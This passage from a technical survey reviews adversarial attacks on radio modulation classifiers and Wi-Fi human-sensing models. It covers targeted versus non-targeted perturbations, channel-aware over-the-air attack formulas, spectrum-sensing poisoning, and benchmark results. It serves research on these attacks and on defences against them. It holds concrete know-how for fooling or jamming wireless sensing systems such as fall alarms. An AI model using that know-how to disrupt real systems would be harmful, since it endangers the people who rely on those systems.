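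The probabilities at the start are 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. The gradient of the loss is 0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) = (0.245, 0.360), which has direction (0.56, 0.83). C contributes more to the gradient than B, even though B is more probable, because C's score rises four times as fast.

A single step in this direction reaches the boundary with C at a length of 0.60, while a step aimed straight at C reaches it at 0.50. The mixed step needs 46% more power because 32% of its power goes to raising B's score, which contributes nothing to the error.

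If the budget allows a length of only 0.55, the single step fails because it raises C's score only to −0.18, below A's score of 0. A step aimed at C raises C's score to 0.20 and succeeds.

A non-targeted attack that recomputes the gradient also succeeds. At the end of the failed step, C's probability has risen from 9% to 36%, so the new gradient points much more towards C. Projected gradient descent, the iterative method from the previous section, moves towards C even though the attacker never specified it, and ends up near (0.04, 0.55), where C's score is 0.19.

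The resulting class can also depend on how confident the model is. Multiplying all three scores by 4 changes no labels, but it raises the model's confidence in A from 67% to 98%. B is now far more probable than C, and the first gradient has direction (1.00, 0.07). A single step in that direction reaches B at a length of 1.00, far from C.

This time, the attack fails even with iteration. With the perturbation limited to a length of 0.55, projected gradient descent started from zero settles near (0.55, 0.005), a local maximum where the label is still A. A perturbation aimed at C would still succeed, and a random restart that began closer to C might too.

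The margin loss has a similar problem. B has the highest score of the incorrect classes at the start, so the first step goes straight towards B and later steps continue that way.

| Single step | Direction | First wrong label | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at C | (0, 1) | C | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy, original scores | (0.56, 0.83) | C | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy, scores multiplied by 4 | (1.00, 0.07) | B | 1.00 |
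| Margin loss | (1, 0) | B | 1.00 |

Two attackers with the same model, input and goal can get different labels because they use different losses. The attacker's method therefore influences the label, but the attacker does not choose the label.

### Any label is at least as easy as a particular one

For a given power budget, let S be the set of test inputs that the model misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. Let S_k be the set that it misclassifies as k under some allowed perturbation. Then S is the union of the sets S_k.

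If an input is in S, some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label k, so the input is in S_k. Conversely, if an input is in S_k, the perturbation that produces k causes an error, so the input is in S.

An ideal non-targeted attack succeeds on at least as many inputs as an ideal targeted attack with the same budget, whichever target class the targeted attack uses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 signals, an attacker can get 300 classified as B and 250 as C, with 100 signals in both groups. The non-targeted attack succeeds on the 450 signals that are in at least one group.

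The same argument applies to power. If P*_k is the least power that produces the wrong label k, then the least power that produces any error is the smallest of the P*_k. In the three-class example, label B requires a perturbation of length 1 and label C requires one of length 0.5, so an error requires only 0.5.

These results hold for perfect searches. A one-step attack tries a single perturbation at full budget, and the three-class example shows that a non-targeted step can miss an error that a targeted step finds. If a paper reports that a targeted attack beat a non-targeted one at equal power, the union argument still holds, because the non-targeted search missed errors that were available within the budget.

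### Two labels

With two labels, targeted and non-targeted attacks have the same goal. The sum in the non-targeted gradient has a single term, p_k(∇z_k − ∇z_y), and the targeted gradient is p_y(∇z_k − ∇z_y). The two differ only by a positive factor, so scaling them to the power budget gives the same perturbation.

In radio, the classifier usually decides only whether a signal is present, so it can make only one kind of error on a given input, a miss if there is a signal and a false alarm if there is not. In a shared band, a missed signal may lead a second device to transmit over the first, while a false alarm leaves a free channel unused.

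An attacker can thus choose which of these errors to cause by timing its transmissions. If it attacks only while a signal is present, every success is a missed signal. But it then has to know when a signal is present, which is what the detector is used to determine.

### Trying every target

With more than two labels, an attacker can try each wrong label in turn and keep the perturbation that uses the least power, as Sadeghi and Larsson do. Each search targets a specific label, but the attack as a whole is non-targeted because the attacker accepts whichever wrong label that perturbation produces. If every search were perfect, the method would find the least power needed to cause an error, as an ideal non-targeted attack would.

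Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues use a version of this against a classifier for 11 modulation types. For each of the 10 wrong types, their algorithm takes one gradient direction and uses bisection to find how much power causes an error. The bisection checks only whether the predicted label differs from the true one. A step aimed at QAM64 that produces QPSK would count as a success, so the stopping rule is also non-targeted, although the paper calls the attack targeted.

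Their best non-targeted attack outperformed the targeted method at most power levels in simulation. They attribute this to the targeted method having only 10 directions to choose from, while the non-targeted attack has no such restriction.

Freedom of direction can't explain an advantage for ideal non-targeted attacks, since a perfect search over all 10 targets would miss nothing. It is a more plausible explanation for the approximate attacks tested, but those also differ in how they compute gradients. The targeted method computes all its gradients at the original signal, while the non-targeted attack recomputes its gradient as it goes, and these repeated steps could account for some or all of the advantage. The simplest non-targeted attack also had freedom of direction and took repeated steps, but it did poorly because it did not adapt the perturbation to the radio path. In the three-class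 example, a one-step search over both targets needs less power than the non-targeted step, so freedom of direction can be a disadvantage if the attacker uses it badly.

In Wi-Fi sensing, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes find that non-targeted attacks on activity recognition succeed far more often than targeted attacks on person identification. On recordings from home devices, with perturbations limited to 10% of the signal's energy, the average success rate was 59% for the non-targeted attacks and 1% for the targeted ones. This comparison also requires care because the two kinds of attack were tested on different tasks.

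The gap does not isolate the difficulty of forcing a particular label, because the task changed along with the goal. The targeted attack also tried up to five wrong labels per recording and combined the successes. That dataset has five people, so five attempts cover all four wrong identities. If "combined" means that reaching any of them counted, the attack was effectively non-targeted, and the low success rate reflects the identification models more than the difficulty of choosing a label.

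### Similar labels

The error that needs the least perturbation power is often between labels that the model already separates poorly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noted that non-targeted attacks on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 labels, can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more interesting errors, they targeted the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

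*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 perturbed images that fooled a model other than the one used to create them. The target model gave about 70% of them a label that was among its five most likely labels for the clean image. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the figure would be below 1%. Of the perturbed images of organisms, 91% were still labeled as an organism.

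There is much less evidence from radio. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, tracked how a modulation classifier labeled single signals as they increased the perturbation power. The classifier mislabeled a BPSK signal once the PSR rose above about −15 dB, but it still chose a linear modulation, the family BPSK belongs to. It mislabeled a QAM16 signal at only about −30 dB, and at the strongest perturbations it labeled the signal QAM64. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the pair of true and target labels.

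Confusion between similar classes can be serious in sensing, although a general review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), calls it "relatively benign", which may be true for sled dogs. QAM16 carries four bits per symbol and QAM64 carries six, so a receiver that decodes a signal with the wrong one gets the message wrong. Falling and lying down are similar movements, but if the model labels a fall as lying down, the alarm does not go off.

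### Dominant labels

Sometimes an attack makes the classifier give mostly the same wrong label, whatever the input was. The clearest example in Wi-Fi sensing is the study by Kim and colleagues, in which a router disturbs activity recognition. On the five-activity dataset they recorded themselves, the classifier labelled most of the perturbed sequences as "turn", although the router did not aim for that label and had no access to the classifier. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a dominant decision region, meaning that perturbations tend to push inputs into a part of the input space that the model assigns to one label. They don't test this explanation separately.

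Image researchers had already seen the same pattern with universal perturbations, where one fixed perturbation has to work on most inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that builds one by going through a set of images, without using a target label. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then projects the total back to the permitted size.

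For GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 labels, the resulting perturbation changed the labels of around 80% of the test images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew an arrow from each original label to the wrong label that most of its images received. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in each group led to a single label. The researchers hypothesize that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later test on a smaller image collection, also found dominant labels, along with strong links between labels of the same category, such as cat and dog.

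A linear classifier shows why a fixed perturbation would favour certain labels. If label k has score w_k·x + b_k, adding δ changes that score by w_k·δ, which is the same for every input x. As δ grows in a fixed direction, the label with the largest w_k·δ eventually overtakes the others on every input. This argument requires only that all inputs be perturbed in the same direction, whatever the size of each label's region. In a real network, the change in score varies between inputs, so several labels can dominate.

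Even when an attacker tries to choose the output class, success depends on the true class and the target. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) ran targeted attacks on a classifier for 24 modulation types and published the success rate for every pair of true and target labels. When they computed a separate perturbation for each signal, the attack succeeded for many pairs, though some targets were much easier to reach than others. With universal perturbations, or with one perturbation per true label, the attack could reach only a few targets, mainly AM-DSB-SC, a form of amplitude modulation, and to a lesser extent 128 QAM.

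Their charts give the share of signals that received the requested label, but not which labels the other signals received. A full confusion matrix, which counts every output for every true label, would show whether a non-targeted attack's errors go to similar labels or to a dominant one. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

A fixed perturbation doesn't always produce the same label. Sandler and colleagues added the same non-targeted universal perturbation to two signals. The classifier labelled the on-off keyed signal as 32 APSK and the 128 APSK signal as 4 ASK.

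### Knowing the label in advance

A white-box attacker has the model, so it can run the classifier on the perturbed input and see the wrong label before transmitting. If it then goes ahead, it has arguably chosen that label.

An attacker that predicts the output class has not necessarily chosen it. Suppose the attacker correctly predicts that its attack on a "fall" recording will produce "walk". If the attacker would have been just as satisfied with "run", the label had no influence on what the attacker did.

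An attacker that discards each perturbation and restarts from another random point until the classifier outputs "run" does choose the label. It is carrying out a targeted attack by trial and error, which can succeed only on inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces "run". A non-targeted attack can also succeed on inputs for which the allowed perturbations produce only other wrong labels, and the attacker loses this advantage by rejecting those labels.

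The prediction is also less reliable over a radio link because the attacker does not know exactly what the receiver will get. Flowers and colleagues took a misclassified BPSK signal with a PSR of −10 dB and added random noise 1,000 times at each of several levels. Noise 17 dB below the signal was enough to restore the correct label in at least a quarter of the trials. When the noise had about half the power of the perturbation, the classifier was right on average. Their QPSK example also reacted to the noise but stayed misclassified, and their 8PSK and QAM16 examples were not sensitive to it.

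An attacker who cannot see the model has even less control over the output class. According to *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021), targeted perturbations rarely produce the intended label when they transfer from a surrogate model to the real one. The paper therefore treats every such transferred attack as non-targeted, even if the attacker had a target in mind.

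### What harm the attack can do

A non-targeted attack is well suited to stopping a sensing system from working. A fall alarm fails if the model gives a fall any other label, and an eavesdropper who needs the modulation type to decode a signal fails if the model gives any wrong type. In both cases, all the wrong labels do roughly the same damage.

Impersonation does depend on the output class. An intruder who wants a gait recogniser to accept them as the owner of a house needs the owner's label. If three residents can open the door, any of their labels will do, which is easier than reaching one particular label but harder than causing any error. A non-targeted attack might produce one of the three by chance, but the attacker can't count on it, and it is very unlikely if the dominant label belongs to somebody else.

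The dominant label also determines which failure an operator sees. If a recogniser labels everything "turn", it misses every fall and never raises a false alarm. If the dominant label were "fall", the same type of attack would set off the alarm continuously. A care home would need to respond differently to each failure, but the non-targeted attacker does not choose which one occurs.

The "turn" result also helps explain how the router's attack could reduce average accuracy to the guessing level without making the outputs look random. If a classifier outputs each label k with probability q_k regardless of the input, its accuracy on class k is q_k. These probabilities sum to 1, so its average accuracy over C classes is 1/C. For example, a classifier that always outputs "turn" gets every turn right and everything else wrong, so its average accuracy over five activities is 20%, the same as for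 random guessing.

Average accuracy can fall below 1/C, the guessing level for C classes, only if the output still depends on the true label. Flowers and colleagues pushed their modulation classifier below this level at a PSR of −10 dB, so its outputs still contained some information about the signals. With two labels and an accuracy of zero, anyone who knows about the attack can recover every correct answer by swapping the labels. With more labels and an accuracy of zero, each output rules out one label, and the outputs can contain much more information if each true label always turns into the same wrong one.

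Zero accuracy is worse than accuracy at the guessing level for somebody who depends on the sensing system, but a router used to hide people's movements from an unwanted observer can hide them better when accuracy is at the guessing level than when it is zero. If the model always outputs "turn", it is right a fifth of the time, but the observer learns nothing from its output about what anyone is doing.

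## Simulated attacks on radio signal classifiers

Researchers first tested attacks on radio classifiers in software, by adding the perturbation directly to stored signals. The simulated attacker knows things a real one could not, including the exact noise in each recording, so the test is close to a worst case for the classifier. Researchers can also easily compare the perturbation's effect with that of random noise of equal power.

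### Perturbations added directly to the input

The usual test set is RML2016.10a, a public collection of 220,000 synthetic signals made with GNU Radio, a software toolkit for radio. Each signal has 128 complex samples, or 256 numbers, and uses one of 11 modulation types. The SNR runs from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. The usual target is VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

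Sadeghi and Larsson trained the network on half of the signals and tested it on the other half. Their white-box attack searches for the wrong label that takes the least perturbation power to produce. At all three SNRs they tested, the network misclassified every signal once the perturbation was about as strong as the receiver's noise (a PNR of 0 dB). Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise also reduced accuracy considerably.

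The paper also tests a second attack, a universal perturbation, and compares it with random noise of equal power, which it does not do for the first attack. The attacker computes the loss gradient for a sample of signals, scales each gradient to length 1 and stacks the resulting vectors gᵢ in a matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction v that maximizes the sum of (gᵢ·v)², and the attacker scales v to the power budget. At a PSR of −10 dB, this single perturbation cut the network's accuracy by half. Gaussian noise of the same power reduced accuracy much less, but the paper shows the difference only on a chart.

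With 50 signals, the method took 0.3 seconds, while the universal attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed for images took between 20 and 31 seconds. However, PCA squares each gradient's component along v, which removes the sign, so a gradient that points against v counts as much as one that points along it. Suppose three signals have gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). PCA picks (1, 0), which raises the loss on the first signal, lowers it on the second and leaves the third unchanged. The direction (0, 1) would raise the loss on the third signal without lowering it on the others. PCA also can't distinguish v from −v, so an attacker should try both.

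Sadeghi and Larsson then tested an attack that required neither access to the model nor precise timing. They computed the universal perturbation on a surrogate, a fully connected network with a very different structure from VT-CNN2, and shifted the perturbation in time by a random amount. It did nearly as much damage as the white-box version, though Flowers and colleagues point out that the attacker still had the whole training dataset.

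Flowers and colleagues attacked a similar network, trained on the same dataset, with the fast gradient sign step. The sign step pushed accuracy below the guessing level at a PSR of −10 dB. Gaussian noise needed about 8 dB more power, or roughly six times as much, to do the same. Even at −30 dB, the sign step reduced accuracy more than noise did.

This 8 dB advantage is far smaller than the 24 dB that Ke and Wang measured on VT-CNN2. The sign step needed similar power in both studies, but noise reduced accuracy to the guessing level of 9% at about −2 dB in the first study and only at +12 dB in Ke and Wang's. An attack's advantage over noise therefore depends on how well the network tolerates noise, as well as on how good the attack is. The best attack on one of Saini and colleagues' neural receivers had a similar advantage of 8.5 dB.

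Longer inputs make a classifier more accurate but also give the attacker more samples to perturb. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of their network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The copy with the longest input was the most accurate without an attack, but it lost its lead once the PSR rose above −55 dB, where the perturbation has about three millionths of the signal's energy. Above −15 dB the order reversed, and the copy with the shortest input was the most accurate.

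### The path from the attacker to the receiver

In these tests the perturbation reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker designed it. A transmitted perturbation first passes through the air, which weakens it and shifts its phase. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues write the received signal as

r = H_tr x + H_ar δ + n,

where x is the transmitter's signal, δ the signal the attacker sends and n the noise. H_tr contains the gains on the path from the transmitter to the receiver, and H_ar those on the path from the attacker to the receiver. Both matrices are diagonal, so each sample has its own gain, a complex number that gives the change in strength and phase. The budget ‖δ‖² ≤ P now limits the power that the attacker transmits.

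Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the received signal, written as complex numbers like the signal itself. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by

Re Σ gⱼ* hⱼ δⱼ = Re Σ (hⱼ* gⱼ)* δⱼ,

where hⱼ is the attacker's gain for sample j, Re takes the real part and the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. This is the same kind of sum as in the one-step solution for a direct attack, with hⱼ* gⱼ in place of gⱼ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives the best perturbation:

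δ = √P · H_ar* g / ‖H_ar* g‖.

Multiplying by H_ar* cancels the phase shift on each path, so every part of the perturbation arrives aligned with the gradient. It also puts more power on the stronger paths, where each unit of power has more effect.

A more obvious idea is to undo the channel by dividing each entry of g by the gain of its path. The receiver then gets a perturbation in exactly the right direction, but the attacker wastes power on weak paths. Suppose there are two paths with gains of 1 and 0.1, the gradient is (1, 1) and the power budget is 1. To undo the channel, the attacker has to send ten times as much amplitude on the weak path as on the strong one, so the weak path takes 99% of the power.

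| Design | Sent | Received | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the channel | (0.10, 1.00) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Ignore the channel | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.07) | 0.78 |
| Multiply by H_ar* | (1.00, 0.10) | (1.00, 0.01) | 1.00 |

Multiplying by H_ar* raises the loss about five times as much as undoing the channel does. An attacker who undoes the channel would need about 25 times the power, or 14 dB more, to raise the loss by the same amount. Ignoring the channel works quite well here, but only because neither path changes the phase.

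Suppose the strong path instead has a gain of −1, which is a phase shift of half a cycle. An attacker who ignores the channel still sends (0.71, 0.71), but the receiver gets (−0.71, 0.07). The linearised loss falls by 0.64, which makes the classifier more confident in the true label. An attacker who adapts to an out-of-date measurement of the channel does even worse. If the strong path's gain was 1 when the attacker measured it but is −1 when the perturbation arrives, the loss falls by 0.99.

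Smaller phase errors also weaken the attack. On a single path, an error of φ multiplies the rise in loss by cos φ, so the attack is half as effective at 60°, has no effect at 90°, and lowers the classifier's loss beyond 90°.

Undoing the channel would be the right choice if the attacker's cap were on the power that arrives at the receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues write the linearised solution this way, as H_ar δ = αg, where α is a scaling factor, although their cap is on transmitted power. Their better design multiplies g by H_ar*, which maximises the rise in the linearised loss. They justify it by saying that it maximises the received power of the perturbation, but this isn't quite right, since an attacker who only wanted to maximise received power would put all the power on the strongest path, whatever the gradient.

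Undoing the channel and multiplying by H_ar* produce the same transmitted signal when every sample has the same gain, so the choice between them matters only if some paths are stronger than others. With equal gains, the attacker only has to get the phase right.

### Which designs work under simulated fading

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues first compared these designs in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) and extended the work in a later paper on channel-aware attacks. Both papers used the VT-CNN2 classifier and the RML2016.10a dataset, with an SNR of 10 dB in most tests. The model of the attacker's channel included Rayleigh fading (random variation in signal strength caused by many overlapping reflections), shadowing by obstacles, and a loss of strength with distance typical of a city.

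They tested three non-targeted attacks, each with the same cap on transmitted power:

- The naive attack splits its power over several gradient steps. It takes the channel into account when it works out where each step has moved the received signal, but not when it chooses the direction to transmit.
- The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) attack first designs a perturbation for a perfect channel. It then looks for a transmitted signal that arrives as close as possible to γ times that perturbation, where γ is a number the attacker chooses.
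- The maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack takes the same steps as the naive attack but multiplies each gradient by H_ar* before transmitting.

The MRPP attack reduced accuracy the most at most perturbation levels, while the naive attack did poorly. MRPP was also the most effective targeted attack, clearly outperforming the one that inverts the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson's original attack, which ignores the path from the attacker to the receiver, barely reduced accuracy when the perturbation was weak. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues attribute this to changes in the perturbation's phase and strength along that path.

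The MMSE attack is a compromise between undoing the channel and multiplying by H_ar*. For each sample, it sends the ideal perturbation multiplied by

γ hⱼ* / (|hⱼ|² + λ),

where the power cap determines λ. If the attacker has enough power to make λ zero, this is the same as undoing the channel and scaling the result by γ. If power is scarce, λ is large compared with |hⱼ|², and the formula approaches multiplication by H_ar*. Raising γ under a fixed power cap makes λ larger, which moves the attack in the same direction.

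If the ideal perturbation in the two-path example is (1, 1), the MMSE attack raises the linearised loss by 0.90 with γ = 1 and by 0.96 with γ = 1.2, compared with a maximum of 1.00. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues also found that the targeted version did better with γ = 1.2 than with γ = 1.

The ranking is more informative than the power levels at which the attacks succeed, because the definition of PNR doesn't specify whether it is measured at the attacker's antenna or at the receiver. The attacker is ten times the reference distance from the receiver, and over that distance the path-loss formula reduces the perturbation's amplitude to 0.2%, a power loss of 54 dB, even before fading and shadowing. The same PNR would therefore describe a far weaker attack if it were measured at the attacker's antenna than if it were measured at the receiver.

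Accuracy under the MRPP attack also fell when the SNR was lower and the PNR stayed the same. This is partly due to how perturbation power is measured, because a lower SNR at a fixed PNR means a higher PSR. A noisier signal is also harder to classify even without an attack.

### Attackers with less information

The MRPP attack needs the model, the input and the channel. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues removed these one at a time.

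An attacker who knows only the statistics of the channel can simulate many possible channels, compute the best perturbation for each and combine these perturbations with PCA. But if the phase of the real channel is completely random, a gain of h is as likely as a gain of −h, so a fixed perturbation lowers the linearised loss as often as it raises it. The attack can still work on channels whose phase makes the perturbation raise the loss, or on inputs with a decision boundary nearby on both sides.

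An attacker who knows the channel but not the input can make a universal perturbation from signals collected earlier. In these simulations, a perturbation made from only 40 signals was more effective than attacks that used the channel's statistics instead of the exact channel, even when those attacks used the exact input. At high power, it was also more effective than the targeted attack that undoes the channel's effect, which used both the exact input and the exact channel.

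Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues also replaced PCA with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of its training data. They trained it on 2,000 perturbations, then averaged the compressed forms of 40 perturbations and expanded the result into a universal perturbation. The autoencoder worked better than PCA when the attacker knew the channel, and about as well when the attacker knew only the channel's statistics.

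In the last test, the attacker did not know the target model and designed the perturbation on a surrogate instead. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but different training data, the attack did about as well as when the attacker knew the model but only the channel's statistics. The attack did much worse when the surrogate had one extra hidden layer. At high power, it was only about as effective as a perturbation designed without considering the channel.

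This is hard to reconcile with Sadeghi and Larsson's result, where using a surrogate with a completely different architecture weakened the attack very little. The fading path is one possible reason, since a perturbation that has lost much of its effect in transit is more likely to fail if the surrogate also differs from the target. But the two studies also built their universal perturbations differently and used different surrogates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

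### Several receivers

A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel has little effect on another receiver, whose channel has different gains and phases. In the simulations of Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, a targeted attack designed for the first of two receivers did not affect the second at all. This protects other receivers but hinders an attacker who wants to fool a network of sensors at different locations.

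The linear solution extends to this case. To raise a weighted average of the receivers' losses, the attacker multiplies each receiver's H_ar* g by its weight, adds up the results, and scales the sum to the power budget. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues used the targeted version of this attack and counted it as successful only if both receivers made an error. At every power level, it did better than an attack that combined two separately designed perturbations.

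Equal weights were best when the two channels had the same statistics. When the fading on the second channel had twice the variance, the best weights tested were two thirds for the first receiver and one third for the second. The attacker needs to give more weight to the receiver with the weaker channel.

### Attacks on spectrum sensing

A device that shares a radio band with a licensed user must listen for that user before it transmits. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attack that makes the device's classifier label the licensed user's signal as noise. The classifier was a small convolutional network that took 16 complex samples as input and labelled them "signal" or "noise", and the licensed user sent QPSK. Because there are only two labels, this targeted attack has the same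 goal as a non-targeted one.

The attacker cannot see the classifier, so it trains a surrogate on the signals it receives itself. It labels them by listening to the device, which transmits when it classifies the channel as noise and stays silent when it detects a signal.

In this setting, the attack's success rose with the perturbation's power up to a point and then fell, because a strong perturbation no longer makes the received signal look like noise. An attacker with access to the device's own classifier could avoid this drop by searching for the right amount of power, and its success levelled off. Searching for the right power on the surrogate worked less well than transmitting at full power.

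The attacker needed more power when it was farther from the device but at the same distance from the licensed user. Moving it away from the licensed user, with its distance from the device fixed, lowered the highest success it could reach at any power, because the signals used to train the surrogate changed and the surrogate approximated the device's classifier less well.

An attacker twice as close to the licensed user did better than one at the location where the surrogate's training signals had the same statistics as the device's, perhaps because the closer attacker received clearer signals to learn from. Changing the surrogate's architecture made almost no difference, unlike in the attacks on VT-CNN2.

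These tests still assumed that the attacker knew its channel to the device and, in most cases, the exact signal the device received. When the attacker used its own received signal instead, the success rate was lower overall and fell further as the power increased. Kim and colleagues report success rates only on charts and do not compare the attack with noise of equal power. The comparison would probably favour the attack, since random noise tends to make a channel seem busier.

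*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) describes an attack on spectrum sensing in which the attacker transmits only during the short period when the device is listening. A conventional jammer has to transmit during the much longer period when the device sends data. If listening takes a tenth as long as sending, an attacker with the same power as the jammer uses a tenth of the energy. The attack substantially reduced the amount of data the device could send.

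In one setup, a device uses a deep neural network to predict from sensing results when the channel will be idle, and an attacker's transmissions falsify those results. If the device only uses the falsified results to decide whether to transmit, this is an evasion attack. If it also retrains its network on them, the same transmissions become a poisoning attack, and the errors can continue after the attacker stops.

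### Timing, hardware and the dataset

A perturbation computed for a particular signal has to line up with it. Flowers and colleagues tested this with a transmitter that adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide the modulation type from an eavesdropper. The two travel together, but the eavesdropper may start its 128-sample window at a different point than the transmitter assumed. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples (half a symbol) raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by 20%.

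Tuning errors also weakened the attack. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by about 10%, even though the classifier had been trained on errors ten times as large and handled them well. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation was much less sensitive to timing, so sensitivity to timing depends on the type of perturbation.

A transmitter that protects itself in this way also has to keep its message readable to the intended receiver. For BPSK, Flowers and colleagues found that a PSR of −8 dB fooled an eavesdropper with a clear signal almost every time. An eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still identified the modulation in 20% of cases, and the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to keep the intended receiver's error rate unchanged. Raising the PSR to −4 dB reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero but raised the extra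 power needed to about 4 dB.

QAM16 packs its symbols more closely, so the same perturbation corrupts more of the message. At a PSR of −4 dB, the intended receiver got about 16% of the bits wrong even without noise. In many cases, the attack degraded that receiver's performance more than the eavesdropper's.

These simulations also leave out obstacles posed by real equipment. Flowers and colleagues mention filters that remove frequencies outside the signal's band, amplifiers that distort the waveform, and converters that round each sample to a limited number of levels. The sign step may be especially vulnerable to filtering because its perturbation jumps between fixed values, and sharp jumps contain high frequencies.

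A separate attacker must also learn the signal in time to respond to it. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) describes an eavesdropper near the transmitter who decodes the signal and sends perturbations in real time. The attack relies on the transmitter keeping the same modulation type for many symbols. A universal perturbation makes the task easier because the attacker doesn't have to match each new signal.

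The shared dataset also limits how much the studies confirm each other. Sadeghi and Larsson, Flowers and colleagues, and Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues all attacked very similar networks trained on RML2016.10a. If these networks rely on a quirk in how the software generated those signals, all three groups could have exploited it.

Flowers and colleagues also found the dataset too narrow for some of their tests, since it has only one input length and few frequency errors. They generated a second dataset, also synthetic, with three input lengths, five modulation types and frequency errors of up to 1% of the sampling rate.

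### Results since 2025

Recent papers on modulation classifiers still treat these attacks as a serious problem. *A Neural Rejection System* tests its defence against a white-box universal perturbation. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes the sign step, a multi-step version with momentum, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the PCA method that Sadeghi and Larsson introduced in 2018. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that as attacks have improved, the limits of adversarial training, which adds perturbed signals to the training data, have become increasingly clear.

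In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), a defended classifier was more accurate than an undefended one under three standard attacks. At the highest perturbation level, the gain was about 25% against the sign step, 34% against projected gradient descent and 51% against the basic iterative method, which repeats small sign steps. The attacks must have removed a lot of accuracy for the defence to recover that much.

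That highest level was a cap of ε = 0.1 on each entry, and its strength relative to the signal depends on how the signal is scaled. With Flowers and colleagues' scaling, a sign step of 0.1 has a PSR of about −8 dB. If the 256 numbers in a signal instead have a total energy of 1, the same step has a PSR of +4 dB, so the perturbation is stronger than the signal.

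## Benchmarks on Wi-Fi and radar recognition of people

Most of the attacks on modulation classifiers target similar networks trained on the same synthetic dataset. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes have built a more varied benchmark for models that recognise people from Wi-Fi signals. The current version covers five neural network architectures and four public datasets, two for recognising activities and two for identifying people. One dataset of each kind comes from NTU-Fi, which was recorded in a laboratory, and the other from CSI-Bench, which was recorded with commercial devices in homes.

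The benchmark first appeared in November 2025. An earlier version used six models, three datasets and somewhat different attacks, and some of its conclusions have since changed. Comparing the two versions helps separate the models' weaknesses from the effects of how the researchers ran the attacks.

The attacks on activity recognition are non-targeted and use APGD. Their perturbation budgets are 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB, from the weakest attack to the strongest.

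### Where the perturbation enters

The attacker in the benchmark has broken into the device that runs the model. The attacker changes the processed CSI just before the model reads it.

*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised software, malicious firmware and unauthorised access to stored recordings as ways to get this kind of access. An attacker outside the device has to influence the CSI while the receiver is estimating it, for example by altering the known symbols in a packet or sending timed interference.

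Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call their results an upper bound because an attacker with a transmitter has less control over the model's input than one who can edit it directly. An attacker who can edit the input could probably overwrite the output as well, so the benchmark is more useful as a bound than as a description of a likely attack.

The bound applies only to the attacker's access. APGD's search may not find the most damaging change, so the true worst-case success rate can be higher than the measured one.

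The budgets also depend on whether the researchers measure the signal's energy before or after normalisation. In the earlier version, they normalised each subcarrier by subtracting its average amplitude and dividing by its standard deviation before passing the data to the model. If a subcarrier has an average amplitude of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation with a typical size of 0.1 after normalisation has a PSR of −20 dB. Compared with the original amplitudes, its PSR is about −40 dB, because most of the original energy was in the constant part that normalisation removed. If the benchmark measures energy after normalisation, its perturbations may be much fainter compared with the received signal than the budgets suggest.

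### Success rates on activity recognition

The table gives the average success rates of the non-targeted attacks in the current version.

| Attack | Budget | NTU-Fi | CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 40 dB | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| White-box | 5 dB | 64.8% | 69.4% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 5 dB | 14.5% | 22.1% |
| Universal perturbation | 10 dB | 44.7% | 46.4% |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes define success as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. Their formula doesn't exclude inputs that the model already got wrong. They must have excluded such inputs in the earlier version, because some success rates there were as low as 0.2% for models that misclassified several percent of clean recordings. If the CSI-Bench figures include errors that the model makes without the attack, part of the 13.2% success rate at 40 dB was not caused by the attack.

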